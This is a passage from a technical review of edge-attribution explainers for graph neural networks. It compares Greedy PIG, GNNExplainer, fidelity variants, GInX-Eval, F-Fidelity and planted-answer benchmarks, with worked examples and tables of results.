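Repeating the scoring helps when edges are redundant. Suppose a score gains 6 if at least one of the edges u and w is present, and 2 if v is present, and the label is preserved only if the score reaches 8. Integrated gradients splits the 6 equally between u and w, so the totals for u, w and v are 3, 3 and 2. The ranking puts u and w ahead of v, so the shortest prefix that preserves the label contains all three edges. Greedy PIG selects u first and then scores the remaining edges again. The total for w falls to 0 because w now adds nothing, so Greedy PIG selects v next. The result, {u, v}, is a smallest subgraph that preserves the label.

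Greedy PIG also finds {p, q} in example A if the edges within each group are interchangeable. Each group's contribution is then divided equally among its edges, so the totals are 3/2 each for p and q and 4/3 each for r, s and t. If Greedy PIG selects p first, the total for q rises to 3, so q comes next. The first ranking would have been enough here, since integrated gradients already ranks p and q highest.

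But Greedy PIG can't remove an edge after selecting it. If we add to example A an edge that raises the score by 2 on its own, Greedy PIG selects that edge first. It then reaches the required 3 only after selecting both p and q, and the first edge stays in the subgraph even though it is unnecessary.

One gradient computation gives the gradients for all the edges, whereas greedy deletion needs a separate run for each edge. Selecting five edges one at a time, with 20 gradient steps per round, takes 100 gradient computations however many edges the graph has. Axiotis and colleagues also describe a version with one gradient computation per round. With the MLP formula above, that version would fail on example A because all the gradients are zero when no edges are present.

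The clearest evidence for Greedy PIG comes from a test on 1,466 images, which measured the predicted class's probability as more and more of the top-ranked pixel values were kept. The area under this curve was 0.85 for Greedy PIG and 0.26 for integrated gradients, and both methods used 2,000 gradient steps. On the citation networks Cora, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, Greedy PIG could remove more than half of the edges with a negligible effect on a GCN's accuracy. However, that test produces one thinned graph for all the papers in a network instead of explaining single predictions.

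### What edge gradients reveal about the explainers

He and Mishne's analysis shows that several of these methods have more in common than their descriptions suggest. Their first result is that, for a network with one linear layer and two classes, GNNExplainer's objective is best when the subgraph contains exactly the edges that push towards the predicted class. In example B, these are a and c.

The second result covers deeper networks and considers one edge at a time. The best mask value for an edge is 1 if raising its weight increases the predicted class's output throughout the range from 0 to 1, and 0 if raising it decreases the output throughout that range. The size penalty adds a constant pull towards 0, which removes irrelevant edges. The entropy term has no effect at a mask value of 1/2, and afterwards it speeds up movement in whichever direction the first step took.

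This suggests a much simpler explainer, which computes the gradients once and keeps every edge whose gradient is positive. He and Mishne compared its masks with GNNExplainer's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two masks are proportional. The similarity was 0.998 for a one-layer model that compares the numbers of red and blue neighbours, and 0.85 for a four-layer model that predicts a node's distance from the nearest infected node.

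The comparison also reveals two weaknesses of GNNExplainer:

- **It treats opposing and irrelevant edges alike.** Both get a value near 0. He and Mishne's remedy for two-class tasks is to run GNNExplainer again for the other class, which brings out the opposing edges.
- **It largely ignores how much an edge matters.** A weakly helpful edge and a strongly helpful one can both end up near 1. A threshold that keeps only ten edges may then have to choose between nearly equal values.

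The second weakness may help explain why GNNExplainer scores 0.54 for edge pertinence in *Measuring What Matters*. The score is the share of steps at which deleting edges in the explainer's order lowers the output more than deleting them in a random order, so 0.54 is little better than chance.

The analysis also shows that, for a linear network, an edge's gradient equals the drop in output from deleting it, if each layer's copy of the edge counts as a separate edge. The two can differ when one weight controls all the copies. In the five-paper example, if the link T–A has weight $\omega$ in both directions, T's first number is $2 + 8\omega + \omega^2$. The gradient at $\omega = 1$ is 10, but deleting the link lowers the number by only 9. The squared term comes from T's own words, which travel to A and back over the same link.

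The second result applies only if the gradient's sign stays constant while the edge's weight changes. He and Mishne found that few edges broke this condition in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification. GNNExplainer's masks still often resembled the positive gradients in graph classification, but the theorem doesn't explain why. It also doesn't cover edges whose effects depend on each other. In example C, where the label holds if x and y are both present or both absent, raising x's weight helps when y is present and hurts when it is absent.

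### Speed against joint effects

The table compares the work each method needs for 200 edges and its results on example A, using the MLP formula above. A gradient computation typically takes a few times as long as a plain run.

| Method | Work for 200 edges | Result on example A |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy deletion | up to 20,100 runs | {r, s, t} |
| GNNExplainer, set to two edges | 100–300 gradients | {p, q} or an arbitrary pair |
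| EiG-Search | about 600 runs | {r, s, t, p} |
| Greedy PIG, up to five edges | 100 gradients | {p, q} after two choices |

A ranking is most useful when someone wants explanations of several sizes, or when there are too many predictions to explain each with a stepwise search. It is least reliable when edges work only in combination or can replace one another. Rescoring the remaining edges after each choice helps when edges can replace one another, and can help when they work only in combination.

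A sensible way to find a small preserving subgraph is to take the shortest prefix of the ranked list that keeps the predicted class, then try deleting each of its edges once. If adding edges never breaks the prediction, binary search finds that prefix in about eight runs for 200 edges. Testing the deletions takes another 12 runs if the prefix has 12 edges. For target P, this method removes the useless link R–U and leaves one complete chain. In example A, with edges ranked by single deletions, the method still returns {r, s, t}, because cutting the list has already removed p and q.

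## Fidelity, sparsity and the problem of unfamiliar inputs

Experiments usually score an explanation by running the model twice more, once on the explanation subgraph alone and once on the graph without it. Suppose a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90 on a graph with 120 edges, and an explainer keeps six of them. The probability is 0.86 on those six edges alone and 0.30 on the other 114. If $p$ is the probability of the originally predicted class, $G$ the full graph and $S$ the explanation subgraph, the three standard scores are

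$$\text{fidelity}^- = p(G) - p(S) = 0.90 - 0.86 = 0.04,$$

$$\text{fidelity}^+ = p(G) - p(G \setminus S) = 0.90 - 0.30 = 0.60,$$

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{|S|}{|G|} = 1 - \frac{6}{120} = 0.95.$$

The low fidelity− means the six edges are almost enough to reproduce the model's confidence. The high fidelity+ means the model loses most of its confidence without them. Both scores can change if the evaluator suppresses messages instead of deleting edges from the graph.

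Some researchers combine the two fidelity scores. Subtracting fidelity− from fidelity+ gives 0.56 here. Amara and colleagues' characterization score takes the harmonic mean of fidelity+ and one minus fidelity−, which gives 0.74 with equal weights. These two combined scores can rank explanations differently. An explanation with a fidelity+ of 0.10 and a fidelity− of 0 has a larger difference than one with scores of 0.60 and 0.55, but a much lower harmonic mean.

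### One name, several scores

Published fidelity scores are often not comparable, because papers use the same name for different formulas. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) uses absolute differences rather than signed ones. In the five-paper example, the link T–A raises the probability of "neural networks" from 0.982 to 0.998. Its signed fidelity− is therefore −0.016, which looks better than the perfect score of 0, while the absolute version is 0.016, which looks slightly worse.

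Other versions of fidelity use predicted labels. *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025) defines fidelity as the share of nodes that keep their predicted label when only the explanation remains, so higher is better. ACC@µ, from the CastX experiments, is the same kind of score at a fixed size. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reverses the usual meanings of Fid+ and Fid−, describing Fid+ as the score for keeping the subgraph and Fid− as the score for removing it.

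The choice of class matters too. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, measure the drop for the true label instead of the predicted one. Suppose the example has two classes and the model's prediction is wrong. The true label then has a probability of 0.10 on the full graph, 0.14 on the explanation and 0.70 on the rest, so both scores change sign:

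| Version of the score | Explanation alone | Explanation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the predicted class's probability | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Change of predicted label (1 = changed) | 0 | 1 |
| Share of labels kept | 1 | 0 |
| Drop in the true label's probability, if the prediction is wrong | −0.04 | −0.60 |

An explanation that accounts well for a mistake gets a very bad fidelity+ in the last row.

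### Comparing explanations of the same size

The full graph has a perfect fidelity− of zero. Zheng and colleagues point out that it also gets the best fidelity+, and that their own improved scores don't solve this problem. A fidelity− of 0.01 from 60 edges is therefore not clearly better than 0.04 from six. A fair comparison uses the same number of edges for every explainer or plots each explainer's fidelity at many subgraph sizes.

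Curves can cross, as in this made-up comparison of two explainers on the 120-edge graph:

| Edges kept | Sparsity | Fidelity− of A | Fidelity− of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 24 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Explainer A has the better average, but B is better at two of the three sizes. An average over the whole curve also includes subgraphs too large to read easily. For minimal preserving subgraphs, fixing the acceptable drop and comparing the number of edges each explainer needs makes more sense. With a limit of 0.05, A needs at most six edges, while B needs more than six.

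A curve also stops being informative when an explainer has no more edges to rank. *GInX-Eval* notes that some methods score most edges zero, so beyond a certain size the evaluation tests an arbitrary order. Its own comparison has this problem on the molecule dataset MUTAG, where the known answers contain 3.9% of the edges on average but the comparison removes 10%. About three fifths of the edges removed under the "true" ranking are therefore arbitrary.

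### Judging an explainer by its own objective

GNNExplainer adjusts its mask to raise the predicted class's probability, which is nearly the same as lowering fidelity−. A low fidelity− shows that this optimization worked and that the final threshold didn't spoil the result, but it is weak evidence that GNNExplainer identifies what the model's prediction depends on better than a method with a different objective.

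An exhaustive search can find the best possible fidelity− at every subgraph size. But in Schlichtkrull and colleagues' task of comparing black and blue edges, it missed most of the edges that the model used.

Adding fidelity+ helps, because a subgraph can preserve a prediction without being necessary for it. However, a low fidelity+ doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. For target P, which has two chains of supporting links, a softmax gives "neural networks" a probability of 0.993 on the full graph. The probability is 0.881 both on either chain alone and after removing either chain. Each chain is a smallest preserving subgraph, yet its fidelity+ is only 0.11, because the other chain still supports the prediction.

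### Why an unfamiliar input can mislead

A model that learned from whole graphs may behave oddly on a graph with most of its edges missing. In MUTAG, the usual explanation for a mutagenic molecule is a nitro group, which has two edges, far fewer than the whole molecule. Zheng and colleagues argue that a classifier's low error rate reflects how it behaves on typical inputs, which don't include a nitro group by itself.

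Suppose a model was trained on no graphs with fewer than ten edges and happens to label all such graphs "harmless". Keeping any six edges would then preserve the label of a harmless molecule but change that of a mutagenic one. The scores would differ greatly between the two classes but would not indicate which edges mattered in the full molecules.

*GInX-Eval* found signs of this on MUTAG. Inside a trained GIN, the vectors for explanations of toxic molecules lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and the model classified these explanations as non-toxic. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025) notes a related problem with keeping only the top-ranked edges, which can break a graph into fragments when the model was trained on connected graphs.

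Unfamiliar inputs can severely affect the ranking of explainers. *GInX-Eval* compared explainers with three artificial edge rankings: the known answer, its inverse and a random order. For graphs made from images of digits, the inverse had the best faithfulness score, which measures how well the explanation alone preserves the probability of the true label. On BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset, the random order did best. Unfamiliar inputs could explain these results, but so could a model that doesn't use the edges labelled as the answer.

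This objection applies to the conclusion that the 114 removed edges played no important part in the original prediction. It doesn't affect the definition of a preserving subgraph, because running the model on the six edges shows whether it predicts the same class.

### Robust Fidelity: removing only a few edges

Zheng and colleagues' solution, Robust Fidelity, keeps the tested graphs close to the original. Let $E_\alpha(\cdot)$ be a random selection that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$. The new scores are

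$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(G) - p(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S))\big],$$

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(G) - p(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S))\big].$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the true label. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary scores. The experiments use $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$ and average over 50 random selections. In the 120-edge example, the new fidelity− keeps all six explanation edges and about 103 of the other 114. The new fidelity+ removes each explanation edge with probability 0.1, so 53% of the selections remove nothing. The resulting scores are small, and only their order is useful.

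To test whether that order is right, Zheng and colleagues took datasets with known answers and gradually corrupted the answers by dropping 0% to 90% of the correct edges and adding 0% to 90% of the others. A good score should get steadily worse as the explanation moves away from the known answer. They measured this with a rank correlation, whose ideal value is −1 for fidelity+ and 1 for fidelity−.

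| Model and dataset | Fidelity+ | Robust fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |

Robust Fidelity gave almost perfect rankings in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. In the eighth, GIN on Tree-Grid, both versions ranked the explanations backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalizes poorly on this task. Alternatively, the model may not use the planted grids, in which case the known answer might be wrong rather than the scores.

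Robust fidelity− also no longer measures whether the explanation is sufficient. Under the majority rule, a target has 21 equivalent links and keeps its label if at least 11 remain, so an explanation with two links is insufficient. But if each of the other 19 links is kept with probability 0.9, the label changes in fewer than one in a million random selections, and the explanation gets an almost perfect score. Any other two links would get the same score. The score is useful for comparing explanations when small changes to the graph affect the prediction, but it can't replace a test of the subgraph alone.

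### GInX-Eval: retraining on pruned graphs

*GInX-Eval* makes the pruned graphs familiar by training the model on them. It adapts ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a method for testing explanations of images, and works as follows:

1. Run the explainer on every graph in the training and test sets.
2. Remove the top-ranked share $t$ of the edges from each graph.
3. Continue training the model on the pruned training graphs.
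4. Measure its accuracy on the pruned test graphs. The score is one minus this accuracy, so a higher score means that the removed edges were more informative.
5. Repeat for larger values of $t$.

On BA-HouseGrid, where the label depends on whether a graph contains houses or grids, accuracy without retraining fell even when the inverse ranking removed irrelevant edges first. After retraining, accuracy stayed level under the inverse ranking. It dropped sharply after 10% of edges were removed in the order set by the known answer, and began to fall after 20% in random order. This is good evidence that unfamiliar inputs caused some of the accuracy loss seen without retraining.

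On most datasets, however, removing random edges hurt accuracy about as much as removing the ground-truth explanation. It hurt accuracy more than removing the edges ranked highest by Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, occlusion, PGExplainer and Bajaj and colleagues' RCExplainer. *GInX-Eval* concludes that these explainers are no better than random.

That conclusion seems too strong. As *GInX-Eval* itself notes, losing a few edges can make a whole motif useless, so random removal can do serious damage by taking one or two edges from each motif. If a random order can do as well as the correct answer, the test doesn't distinguish precise explanations from scattered ones very well.

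Retraining can also leak information about the label. Suppose an explainer removes nitro groups from mutagenic molecules and ring bonds from harmless ones. The retrained model could learn that a broken ring means "harmless" and remain accurate even though the informative edges are gone. The explainer would then score poorly because its choices were so closely related to the class.

### F-Fidelity: one round of random training

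*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids this leak by training a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing. The removals don't depend on any explainer, so the same copy can be used to evaluate every explainer. Comparing two image explainers took 4,026 seconds in total with this method and 7,378 seconds with ROAR, which needs a new model for each explainer.

The evaluation then removes no more than the copy has learned to handle. If training removes up to a share $\beta$ of $m$ input elements and the explanation contains $s$, the shares removed from the explanation and from the rest are

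$$\alpha^+ = \min\Big(\alpha, \frac{\beta m}{s}\Big), \qquad \alpha^- = \min\Big(\alpha, \frac{\beta m}{m-s}\Big).$$

The default values are $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. For the 120-edge graph, the limit is 12 edges. The test would remove three of the six explanation edges for fidelity+ and 12 of the other 114 edges for fidelity−.

With these limits, the curve can also suggest roughly how many edges matter. Suppose exactly six edges matter and the explainer ranks them first. If the explanation contains six, 12 or 24 edges, the fidelity+ test removes three of the important ones on average. If it contains 60, the test can remove only 12 edges, which include 1.2 of the important ones on average. The score therefore rises until the explanation includes all six, stays roughly level and then falls. F-Fidelity found this pattern in experiments on images where the true explanation covered 10%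 to 25% of the pixels.

Its main experiments use images, time series and text, not graphs. They add increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation and check whether each score ranks the results correctly. For Grad-CAM explanations on the image collection CIFAR-100, fidelity+ should have a rank correlation of −1. F-Fidelity came closest, at −0.60, followed by Robust Fidelity at 0.20, the ordinary score at 0.81 and ROAR at 0.99. Fidelity− ranked the explanations correctly under all four methods.

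On text, the ordinary scores already worked well, probably because the text models were less sensitive to missing inputs. Masking 10% of the pixels lowered an image model's accuracy from 73.2% to 41.8%, while masking 10% of the words lowered a text model's only from 82.5% to 79.8%. The same check is easy to run on graphs. If deleting random edges barely affects a model's accuracy, moderate removals are probably safe to interpret, although this wouldn't justify removing 95% of the edges.

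### A retrained model is a different model

The main objection to methods that retrain is that they test a different model from the one whose prediction needs explaining. Suppose two edges, u and w, always carry the same information, and the original model uses only u. Removing u destroys that model's prediction, but a model retrained without u can learn to use w and recover the accuracy. The score then shows that u was replaceable in the data, even though the original model depended on it.

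This objection applies most strongly to GInX-Eval because it retrains on graphs without the edges being evaluated. It measures how much information about the true label is found only in the removed edges. This is useful for checking a dataset's known answers, but it doesn't show why a particular model made its prediction.

F-Fidelity's random training probably changes the model less, but the change can still matter. In one experiment on detecting mechanical faults, accuracy on complete inputs rose from 82.2% to 86.4%, so at least 4% of the predictions changed. The paper also reports that training with more missing inputs made the copy more robust but reduced its agreement with the original. An evaluator should at least report how often the two models agree on the full graphs, and exclude the cases where they disagree.

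Robust Fidelity avoids the problem by leaving the model unchanged, but it tests a weaker kind of sufficiency. No option is perfect, because a small subgraph by itself is unlike the training data, and making it more familiar changes either the input or the model. Di Mauro and colleagues add that all three methods change only the evaluation, while many explainers also run the model on altered graphs when choosing edges.

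### Explanations that score well but don't explain

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them* (Azzolin et al., 2026) shows that an explanation can score highly even if it is unrelated to how the model makes its predictions. The paper studies self-explainable networks, which consist of an extractor and a classifier.

In their example, every graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node with no links. The correct label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red and 0 otherwise. The extractor could count the red and blue nodes itself, then return the violet node for label 1 and the green node for label 0. The classifier only has to learn this code. The network always predicts the correct label, but its explanations consist of nodes that appear in every graph and carry no information about the label.

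Common tests can miss this. If we keep only the green node, the red and blue counts are both zero. Neither is more than the other, so the extractor returns the green node again and the prediction stays the same. Deleting edges doesn't help either, because it doesn't change the number of nodes of each colour.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that several well-known self-explainable designs can reach the best possible accuracy with such explanations. The proof assumes an extractor that makes all-or-nothing choices and a set of nodes that occurs in every graph. It does not show that training usually ends this way, only that it can.

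Their proposed remedy, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), tries many graphs between the explanation and the full input. For a model $f$, an explanation $R$ and a measure $d$ of the difference between outputs, it is

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big).$$

If $d$ only records whether the class changes, a score of zero means that the prediction holds whichever parts of the input are added back. A prime implicant explanation gives the same guarantee but must also be minimal. The test exposes the green node once it includes a graph with that node and more blue nodes than red. It would also reject {a} in example B. The ordinary fidelity− of {a} is zero because edge a alone preserves the label, but adding b changes the label.

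To compare scores, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to give irrelevant explanations while still classifying accurately. For each score, they tried up to 50 changes per graph. With a sufficiency score, they rejected an explanation if any change altered the predicted class. The table gives the percentage of these irrelevant explanations that were rejected under each score, as a range over three network designs.

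| Dataset | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Robust fidelity− | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12–32 | 15–27 | 0–11 | 48–49 |
| Digit images | 65–93 | 38–58 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21–70 | 4–5 | 70–75 | 94–97 |
| Sentences | 8–51 | 9–44 | 4–14 | 49–62 |

EST was much more reliable, but with 50 tries it still missed about half of the bad explanations on two datasets. More tries raised its rejection rate to about 65%, while the other scores gained little or levelled off at around 17%. A bad explanation can therefore still pass the test, because the test usually covers only a tiny share of the possible graphs.

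The problem also appeared in networks not trained to mislead. One design classified digit images with 87% accuracy while highlighting background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. Another design highlighted the digits, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations.

EST can reject a good explanation because one of the intermediate graphs is itself an unfamiliar input, a risk that Azzolin and colleagues accept to catch more bad explanations. It also can't detect unnecessary edges. One network returned whole sentences as explanations, and EST rejected none of them. A low EST score is therefore informative only alongside the size of the explanation.

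No single faithfulness measure seems sufficient for evaluating explanations. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) found that explanations that score well on one measure can score badly on another.

### Tests against planted answers

Another approach is to create data in which the correct explanation is known. Researchers attach a pattern, such as a five-node house, to a random graph and let the pattern determine the label. They then check whether the explainer ranks the pattern's edges above the others. This test doesn't require running the model on pruned graphs, so it avoids unfamiliar inputs.

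However, as Himmelhuber and colleagues' house model showed, a model may need only part of the pattern, so an accurate explanation can get a low score. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) found a similar shortcut in a model that had learned to recognize several planted patterns. The examples it generated for some classes didn't match the true patterns, which suggested that the model relied on only part of them. Tests on graphs designed to contain misleading patterns confirmed this, because the model classified many of them as "House-X" although they didn't contain the House-X pattern. High accuracy on ordinary test graphs doesn't rule out such a shortcut, which may work on nearly all of them.

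The planted patterns may also be too easy to find. Tortorella (2025) argues that generated datasets exaggerate how well explainers work, while realistic datasets with known answers are so scarce that chance can decide a comparison. Tortorella proposes building known answers into graphs from real classification tasks. These graphs are more realistic, but a trained model could still use something other than the intended answer.

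### A model whose reasons are known

*A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson, 2025) avoids this uncertainty by setting the model's weights by hand. It follows an approach that *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers* (Monti, Bajardi and colleagues, 2024) used for feature-level explanations.

Their network predicts a node's class by majority vote. Nodes with a known label start with (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the others start with (0, 0). Each layer adds the neighbours' vectors, subtracts each class's total from the other's, and replaces negative numbers with zero. A node with two neighbours in the first class and one in the second therefore gets (2, 1), then (1, −1), and finally (1, 0). Before the second layer, the network scales each vector to length one, so every neighbour with a clear majority gets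 an equal vote.

Nerini and colleagues call a set of edges important if removing it takes away the predicted class's majority and removing any smaller part of it doesn't. An edge counts as relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. In a two-layer network, this includes two kinds of edge:

- an edge to the target from a neighbour that votes for the predicted class;
- an edge to one of those neighbours from a node that started with the predicted class.

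These rules don't cover ties. Suppose one of the target's neighbours votes for the predicted class and another is undecided because it has one supporter of each class. Deleting the edge to the undecided neighbour from its supporter of the predicted class makes that neighbour vote for the other class, and the target loses its majority. That edge is important under the definition, but the rules don't include it.

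The definition also requires more than a minimal preserving subgraph. Azzolin and colleagues' 2025 result on which deletions can change a prediction implies that an edge is relevant in this sense exactly when it belongs to at least one prime implicant explanation. All four links are therefore relevant for target P. An explainer that returned a single chain would find a smallest preserving subgraph but only half of the relevant edges.

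Nerini and colleagues ran this network on three citation networks, gave 80% of the nodes their true labels and explained 100 predictions in each. They scored the edge rankings by the area under the precision–recall curve, where a perfect score is 100. Precision, the share of selected edges that are relevant, matters here because irrelevant edges are so common. If 10 of 1,000 edges are relevant and an explainer selects those 10 plus 20 others, it has selected only 2% of the irrelevant edges, but those edges make up two thirds of its explanation.

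| Explainer | Cora | PubMed | ogbn-arxiv | ogbn-arxiv, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 99.1 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 95.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 99.5 | 98.8 | 92.1 | 96.9 |
| Deconvolution | 91.3 | 95.3 | 65.7 | 96.2 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 99.4 | 98.9 | 97.5 | 99.2 |

Explainers often gave a high score to an edge two steps from the target even when they had marked the next edge on the path as unimportant. Nerini and colleagues' correction, in the last column, lowers the score of any edge whose message has to continue over an unimportant one. The same correction would help with any ranking for node classification, because an edge can't affect the target if its path is broken.

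The size of the model's weights also caused a problem. In dense graphs, Deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation gave many edges scores so close to zero that their ranking became unreliable. Multiplying the weights by a constant below 1 improved the explanations considerably without changing any predicted class. An explainer can therefore fail for numerical reasons even when the model's logic is simple.

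The scores on Cora and PubMed are encouraging, but they come from a model that only takes a majority vote. GNNExplainer also ran for 10,000 steps, far more than in its original experiments. A trained GCN combines hundreds of word features with learned weights, and edges may interact in ways they don't in a majority vote. The hand-built model can expose clear faults in an explainer, but an explainer that succeeds on it still needs testing on trained models.

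## Comparisons on citation and social networks

Experiments on node classification mostly use the same few citation and online community graphs. Nobody knows the correct explanation for any prediction on these graphs, so researchers compare explainers by fidelity, size and running time, but how they measure all three varies between studies.

### Six common graphs

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Meaning of an edge | Label to predict |
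|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 papers | 10,556 | 7 | citation | subject |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 papers | 9,104 | 6 | citation | field of computer science |
| PubMed | 19,717 papers | 88,648 | 3 | citation | subject |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 papers | 2,315,598 | 40 | citation | area of computer science |
| FacebookPage | 22,470 verified pages | 342,004 | 4 | mutual like | politician, government body, television show or company |
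| Reddit | 232,965 posts | 114,615,892 | 41 | the same user commented on both posts | community |

These counts include both directions of each link, so Cora's is about twice the 5,429 citation links that Kipf and Welling reported. Papers don't always follow this convention. Qiu and colleagues count both directions for Cora but list 1,166,243 edges for ogbn-arxiv, almost exactly half the figure in the table.

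The graphs differ greatly in density. A paper in Cora has about four neighbours on average, while a post in Reddit has about 490. All the posts in this Reddit dataset form one graph, whereas each thread is a separate graph in the collection of Reddit threads on which CastX preserved fewer than half of the predictions.

### Why small subgraphs often work

A citation network records each paper's subject and citations, but not which citations indicate the subject. It therefore has no ground-truth explanations, unlike a synthetic dataset with planted patterns. Even if an expert marked the citations that indicate the subject, a trained model might use others.

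Papers also tend to cite papers on the same subject, so many different edges can support the same prediction. Suppose a target paper uses "neuron" and "chromosome" once each. Four of its neighbours use "neuron" twice, and a fifth uses "chromosome" twice. A one-layer model that adds up these counts over the full graph gets 9 for "neuron" and 3 for "chromosome", so it predicts "neural networks". Any one of the four edges from "neuron" papers is enough to preserve this prediction, so an explainer that picks one edge at random succeeds 80% of the time. Any three of the five edges also preserve it.

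The test is even easier when the target's own words preserve the prediction without any edges. Qiu and colleagues construct an extreme case of this in a proof about the difficulty of their search problem. Every node in their tree has the same features and label, so any subtree that contains the target preserves its label.

A low fidelity− score on these graphs is therefore weak evidence that an explainer found the right edges. Comparing that score with the scores of random subgraphs of the same size would show how much the explainer's choice of edges matters.

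### Onion peeling on Cora, Facebook and ogbn-arxiv

Qiu and colleagues compared onion peeling, which deletes edges from the outermost hop inwards, with four other methods for explaining a GCN's predictions: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, CF² and MOExp. CF², by Tan and colleagues, combines the factual and counterfactual tests, while MOExp looks for good trade-offs between them. Onion peeling could return up to ten subgraphs for each target.

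The main measure, the integrated preference score, converts fidelity+, fidelity− and sparsity so that higher is better, then averages the three over all the subgraphs an explainer returns. On Cora, onion peeling scored 2.81 times as high as CF², 1.79 times as high as MOExp, 1.51 times as high as PGExplainer and 1.34 times as high as GNNExplainer. The often-quoted figure of 2.8 therefore refers to the comparison with CF², the weakest competitor.

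Explainers with the same combined score can also differ greatly in fidelity and sparsity. A subgraph with converted scores of 0.2 for fidelity+, 0.9 for fidelity− and 0.9 for sparsity has the same average as one with 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. The first subgraph is much smaller, but removing it affects the prediction much less. The comparison doesn't include the number of targets or the typical number of edges in a subgraph, so readers can't convert the ratio of 2.81 into fidelity or size.

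In a further test on Cora with a three-layer GCN, onion peeling still had the best combined score when it returned only one subgraph instead of ten. Most of its competitors also return one, so this test removes the possible unfair advantage of returning more.

On ogbn-arxiv, onion peeling was 8.2 times as fast as GNNExplainer, the fastest competitor, but on average it was only 2.05 times as fast. These figures are hard to reconcile. If 2.05 were the plain average over the study's five real graphs, onion peeling would have averaged about half GNNExplainer's speed on the other four, yet Qiu and colleagues report that it was faster overall. They may have left ogbn-arxiv out of the average or calculated the average in another way.

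FacebookPage was the only social network in this comparison. Onion peeling took about 150 seconds on it, but calculating the time per explanation would require the number of targets. Onion peeling's combined score on this graph was among the best, while the combined scores of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer differed considerably from their scores on other graphs.

In the Facebook examples, the direction of the search also affected the explanation. For a page that the model labelled "politician", growing a subgraph outwards first produced small factual explanations made of direct links to television shows, government bodies and companies, while peeling first produced larger counterfactual explanations that reached two hops from the page. Someone looking for a small preserving subgraph would probably prefer the factual explanations.

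### Robust witnesses on CiteSeer

In their 2024 experiments on robust witnesses, Qiu and colleagues used a three-layer GCN and 20 target papers from CiteSeer. They allowed up to 20 changes to the graph outside the witness. They measured fidelity by changes in the predicted label rather than changes in probability.

| Explainer | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Nodes and edges in total | Change in explanation after disturbance |
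|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGExp | 0.79 | 0.05 | 66 | 0.32 |
| CF² | 0.47 | 0.06 | 132 | 0.68 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 0.65 | 0.13 | 78 | 0.72 |

The last column gives the number of edits needed to turn the old explanation into the new one, divided by the size of the larger of the two. RoboGExp's explanations changed about half as much as those of the other methods, which is the clearest evidence for its robustness.

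Its 0.01 advantage over CF² in fidelity− is negligible, because with 20 target papers, one changed label moves the score by 0.05. Several scores aren't multiples of 0.05, so they are presumably averages over repeated runs.

RoboGExp's 66 nodes and edges include the 20 targets. The other 46 amount to only a little more than one extra node and one edge per target. This fits the expectation that, in a citation network, very little of a paper's neighbourhood is often enough to preserve its prediction.

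The comparison of sizes is uneven, however, because RoboGExp builds one explanation for all 20 papers, while the other methods explain each paper separately and their totals may include shared nodes and edges more than once. Keeping both fidelity scores good became harder for every method when the number of targets rose from 20 to 100.

RoboGExp took 58.6% as long as CF-GNNExplainer and 12.03% as long as CF². Qiu and colleagues also ran it on Reddit, but only to test how well it scales, so that experiment gives no evidence about the quality of explanations on a social network. Going from two processor threads to ten cut the running time by 70.7%.

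### GNNShap: importance from thousands of subgraphs

GNNShap gives each edge an approximate Shapley value, the measure that SubgraphX uses to score subgraphs. It works as follows:

1. Remove edges that can't affect the target.
2. Draw at least 10,000 random subgraphs of every size, with more very small and very large ones.
3. Run the model on each subgraph.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the model's output by adding up one number for each edge present. These numbers are the edges' scores.

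In example A, the exact Shapley values equal the integrated gradients scores, so p and q are again the two highest-scoring edges. Together they form the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction.

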